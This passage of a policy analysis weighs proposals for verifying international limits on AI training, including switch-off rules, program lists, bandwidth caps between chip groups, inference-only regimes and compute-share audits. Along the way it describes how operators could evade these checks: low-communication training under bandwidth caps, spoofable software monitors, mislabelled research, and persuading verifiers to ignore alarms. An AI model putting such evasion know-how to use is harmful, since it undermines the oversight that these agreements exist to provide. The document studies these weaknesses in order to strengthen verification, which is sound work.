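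War on the Rocks argues that attempts to solve one part of the problem can make another worse. If inspectors collect less, more doubt remains, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive checks. AI that is better at finding forbidden runs in the data is also better at extracting secrets from it. A state has to consider what a rival might infer in ten years from records it hands over today.

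Satellites and remote sensors have already replaced some inspection visits. The article accepts the optimistic argument that technology lets inspectors see more while intruding less, but calls it incomplete. It proposes that the equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what leaves the building. It treats the idea that this could work against a hostile state as conjecture.

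The neutron measurements give some reason for hope, because they identified a missile without showing how its warheads worked, and the Soviet Union accepted them. The network recorder that Cankaya and colleagues propose is also meant to let inspectors check what they need to without seeing sensitive details. Neither fully meets the objection, since even a series of yes-or-no answers may reveal when a laboratory begins and ends its experiments. Inspectors could combine the answers and delay their release, but that would also delay any warning.

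The danger from stored data also depends on how long the secrets in it stay sensitive. A company might accept an inspector who has to keep silent for two years if its secrets go out of date as quickly as Scher and Thiergart think possible. A weapons laboratory could not, because its codes may describe warheads that will remain in service for decades.

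## Proposed rules that leave less to tell apart

Most earlier inspectors had to work with the permitted activity as it already existed. Negotiators of an AI agreement could instead restrict what declared machines may run, or how their chips are connected, so that inspectors can more easily tell hidden training from permitted computing. Such rules shift work from the verifier to honest operators, and a research centre would often have to do more of it than a chatbot company.

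### Machines switched off

The simplest rule would keep the machines off until inspectors have a way to check them. Inspectors would only need to count the chips and confirm that they stay off. They would not have to read any code, and the rule would work for old chips without security features. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even when every other check leaves doubt, provided that all the chips are in monitored buildings. The rule would also give operators a reason to help develop better checks, because they would lose money every day their machines are off.

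*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this rule as a fallback. The treaty would halt the development of AI far more capable than humans until developers can do it safely. AI companies could still serve their existing models (Scher, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026). But where inspectors cannot be sure enough of what the chips are doing, Article VII of the treaty requires the operator to power them off.

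This clause matters for non-AI uses of the chips because it depends on what inspectors can establish, not on the machine's declared purpose. A weather program could keep running if inspectors were satisfied that it was not AI training, but a secret weapons code could fail the same test even if its operator was honest.

The main objection is the harm such rules could do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information through verification, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Those costs would rise with the number of machines switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten want checks that make a shutdown unnecessary because they expect governments to be more willing to join if permitted work can continue.

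### A list of permitted programs

A treaty could require each site to submit a list of programs and run nothing else. Inspectors would record a signature for each listed program. They would no longer have to decide whether an unfamiliar trace came from training or from an unusual simulation, because either would be a violation.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a stronger check that puts a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared program, and its enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips.

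A list, like the signature check itself, suits a weather service better than a research centre, whose users keep changing their programs. The two sides would also have to agree on who may add to the list. If inspectors could refuse a program, they could delay another country's research, but if they could not, an operator could list a training program under a scientific name.

An agreement could relax the rule by letting unlisted programs run on a small, separate part of each site. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a 2% allowance would be 200 chips. In a year, those chips could do about 1.4% of a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would be acceptable under a rule that only restricts runs above that threshold, but not under a ban on all training. The allowance would also be far too small for centres where unlisted programs make up 20% to 40% of the work.

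### Slow links between groups of chips

A third rule would make large training runs impractical by limiting how much data chips can exchange. Copies of a model have to share gradients during training, while copies that serve users can work independently. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of chips (for example, 128) with fast links inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else, which would carry text but not gradients. Inspectors would need physical access to the network but not to the code.

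*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compares the traffic needed to train and to serve DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. The model's gradients take up about 1.34 terabytes. If each group of chips sends and receives that much in every 10-second training step, the traffic averages about 260 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips serving the model produces at most about 720,000 tokens a second, which is 1.4 megabytes a second at two bytes per token. Training therefore needs well over 100,000 times as much traffic as serving.

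They tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100s each:

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes a second |
| Training that rarely exchanges updates | bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second |
| Generating images | up to 0.7 megabytes a second |
| Serving text | about 0.01 megabytes a second |

A limit of 1 megabyte a second separated all the training from all the inference, although loading a model at the start briefly exceeded it. The test was small, and the monitor ran as software on the operator's own machines, a setup that Sarbakysh and Moskvin call trivially spoofable. A treaty would need a device on the cable itself, like the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose.

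The communication limit does not stop a group from training a model by itself, but 128 H100s would do only about 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 100 days, less than half of even the 10<sup>24</sup>-operation limit that Rahman describes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that the communication limit may not prevent reinforcement learning or low-rank adaptation, which need less communication than full pre-training.

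Low-communication training across many groups of chips is the greater threat. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a reasonable bandwidth limit to slow training by a factor of about 100, but it could slow low-communication training much less. By Rahman's figures, a compressed update for a model with 250 billion weights is about 3.3 gigabytes, which would take 55 minutes to send at 1 megabyte a second. A group of 128 H100s would need about 12 minutes to compute 50 steps of half a million tokens each. If the groups exchanged updates after every 50 steps, training would take five to six times as long as without the limit.

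That figure holds only if low-communication training works at this scale, which is unproven. A run on 60,000 H100s would involve about 470 groups, but Rahman's main evidence covers at most 16 copies of a model. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale.

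### A weather model behind a slow link

Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test weather simulation. A rough calculation suggests that the effect would depend on the size of the weather model. In the earlier example, each chip handled a block of 200 by 200 columns of air. A group of 128 chips would then hold 5.12 million columns, enough to cover the Earth with a grid spacing of about 10 kilometres, so a global forecast at that resolution could run inside one group. Getting the results out would be harder. A single snapshot with 100 layers and ten 32-bit numbers per cell takes up about 20 gigabytes, which would take almost six hours to send at 1 megabyte a second.

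A simulation with a 1-kilometre grid would need about 100 groups of chips, and each group would have to send the data at the edge of its region to its neighbours at every time step. If a group's chips are arranged 16 by 8, the edge contains 9,596 columns. With 100 layers and ten 64-bit numbers per cell, the edge data comes to about 77 megabytes, which would take about 77 seconds to send. If each step covers 10 seconds of weather, simulating one day would take more than a week.

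To simulate a day in an hour, each group would need about 184 megabytes a second. Ordinary training of the 250-billion-weight model would still be impractical at that speed, because the uncompressed gradients would take about 45 minutes to send at each step. But a compressed update would take 18 seconds, so low-communication training would hardly slow down. A limit loose enough for the largest weather simulations would therefore do little to prevent low-communication training, the method most likely to evade it.

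Delays on the links would cause a separate problem for weapons codes, because all the chips have to wait at every time step until they have a shared value for its length.

### Science on other chips

An agreement could avoid this conflict by keeping simulations off AI chips. Inspectors would then mainly have to check what hardware a weather centre has, which they could do during occasional visits. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to define certain chips as AI chips and exclude the rest, as US export controls do. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise leave ordinary processors and consumer GPUs out of their analysis.

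This rule is weak when applied to the fastest scientific machines. China's LineShine has no accelerators, but at its benchmark speed it would do 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about a day and a half. Training would take longer, but an agreement with a low threshold still could not exempt a machine just because it uses ordinary processors. It would have to limit the speed of the whole machine.

A related option is to disable the low-precision units that make AI chips fast. El Capitan can do about 2.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> 64-bit operations a second at peak. At 40% of that speed, it would need almost three years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, compared with two to five months using 16-bit numbers. It would still reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about ten days, so the restriction would help enforce a high threshold but not a low one.

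Inspectors would also need to confirm that the operator had not switched the units back on. The restriction would slow more scientific work as more scientists use those units to emulate 64-bit arithmetic. Existing centres would lose some of the speed they paid for or have to buy other machines.

### Inference only

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out that a state that claims to use its chips only for inference has to prove it. A treaty that allowed only inference from approved models would make this easier to prove. The weights would never change, so the verifier could rerun any sampled reply on a known model and would not have to work out how much training had taken place.

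Such a rule could also use crude measures that would be unacceptable on a machine with permission to train. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists several, including wiping the chips' memory every few minutes and recomputing outputs to leave almost no room for hidden messages. It argues that any one of them would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, unless AI greatly sped up their research. Governments could use that year to build better checks. The estimate is not based on tests, but it makes a good case for measures that only need to work temporarily.

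A more drastic version would build the rule into the hardware. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years, during which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that these chips would restrict operations needed for training and could be set up to run only approved models. Inspectors could then concentrate on chip designs and factories.

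But the world already has many chips that can train AI models. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and inspectors would have to monitor these or have them switched off. Scientists would also need another supply of chips, because hardware designed only for language models might not run a weather simulation.

An inference-only rule also forbids some harmless work. A weather service could keep using a trained forecasting network but could not retrain it on new observations, however small the job. The rule leaves open whether an approved model may generate rollouts for training elsewhere.

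### What to build first

AI 2040 is a set of recommendations from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes how its main plan would begin. The United States and China would declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world would pause new training runs, probably with inference-only verification. Training would resume after long negotiations. According to Lui, the plan explicitly puts inference-only verification first and verified training second.

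The argument for this order is that governments could start a pause with the simpler tools and develop the harder ones while it lasts. A comment on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adds that if AI inspectors had to look for forbidden kinds of training, they would probably raise many false alarms, and a cheating operator could persuade the verifier to ignore the alarms. A list of approved models or a fixed limit on operations would leave less to argue about.

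In December 2026, Lui warned against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification. She does not consider the approach useless, and she does not want to go straight to verifying training.

The plan's own reasoning supports her warning. The summary gives two objections to a permanent pause: it would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, and a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed. If the pause has to end, governments will need a way to verify training by then. If work on it starts too late, they would have to extend the pause or let training resume without checks.

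Still, a pause without inference checks would probably mean closing data centres, so it makes sense to finish those checks first. The disagreement is mostly about how much effort to devote to training verification in the meantime. Training is harder to verify and may take longer, so the case for starting on it now seems strong, even for people who accept the plan's order.

Neither approach deals with progress in algorithms. One reader objected in a comment that *AI 2040 Plan A* does nothing to stop research that might find a much more efficient way to train. Such a discovery would reduce the computing a cheat needs to hide. The MIRI draft would restrict this research too, but inspectors would then have more to tell apart. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s would be 0.08% of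 the capacity of a site with 10,000 accelerators, far below what any power meter could resolve. Scher therefore also considers whistleblowers, interviews and reviews of code.

### Shares of a company's computing

Dean and Larsen would limit the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable, which would slow AI development without banning training. In their example, this share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% of the computing then serves customers.

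Each entry in the company's log of GPU-hours would include details such as the chip type, the time and the user. AI software and human reviewers would sort the jobs by purpose. Capabilities research would include training, experiments with algorithms and data, and any internal inference that supports them. Rollouts for a new model would therefore count, although a power sensor would register them only as inference. Conversations with customers would count too if the company later trained on them. In the example without a limit, these conversations make up 2% of all computing, and other capabilities research makes up 64%.

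The company would convert different chips into a common unit, estimate how much capacity was idle, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classed as something other than capabilities research. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could withstand strong pressure to cheat. They identify seven kinds of attack, including using outside computing and mislabelling capabilities research. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is an estimate, not a trial result. It can hold only if auditors know about all the computing the company uses and can recognise capabilities research, which Dean and Larsen admit is hard to define precisely. The log would also lack transcripts for customers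 whose data the company has promised not to keep.

An error of 6% matters little if the aim is to reduce a share from 66% to 20%, but more if the aim is to prevent any large run. If the figure means 6% of all computing, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could misreport 60,000 of them, enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief from scientific advisers, lists the split of computing between training and inference among the things inspectors can verify now or soon. That is plausible for a company that opens its records to an auditor, but the laboratory tests give less reason to believe it about a state. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also doubts that checking only totals, such as the share of computing used for training, would be enough.

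Dean and Larsen's log is designed for AI companies. Its four types of work are research and development, inference for customers, internal inference, and monitoring for misuse. A weather centre or weapons laboratory would need other categories, and a government would have to let an auditor see what its scientists were running.

### Eight proposals and the scientific machine

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals for international agreements. These were the MIRI draft, the reports by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, and proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre, Wasil and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. None of the comparison's categories is specific to scientific or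 military computing. The last column of the table adds what some of the proposals offer for such work.

| Proposal | Sensors outside the chip | Reruns of declared work | Limits on links between chips | Scientific or military computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no | no | yes | no specific measure listed |
| MIRI draft | yes | yes | yes | switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify |
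| Miotti and colleagues | no | no | no | no specific measure listed |
| Aguirre | no | no | yes | no specific measure listed |
| Wasil and colleagues | no | no | no | no specific measure listed |
| Harack and colleagues | yes | no | yes | expects severe political difficulty over AI-enabled weapons |
| Baker and colleagues | yes | yes | no | move simulations to other chips, replace them with neural networks, or use less confidential checks |
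| Scher and Thiergart | yes | yes | yes | exclude chips not defined as AI chips |

All eight proposals except Aguirre's include on-site inspectors. Inspectors could at least count the chips in a weather centre, but a verifier would probably need both outside sensors and reruns to find out what those chips were doing, and only three proposals combine the two. According to the comparison, the MIRI draft is also the only proposal with export controls on non-AI chips, so it goes furthest towards covering machines like LineShine.

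If a weapons laboratory refuses both sensors and reruns, the only options are to switch the machine off or exempt it. An exemption could carry a size limit. To stay below 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year, an exempt machine could sustain at most about 3.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second during training. The lowest estimate for El Capitan is 7.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>, more than twice that.
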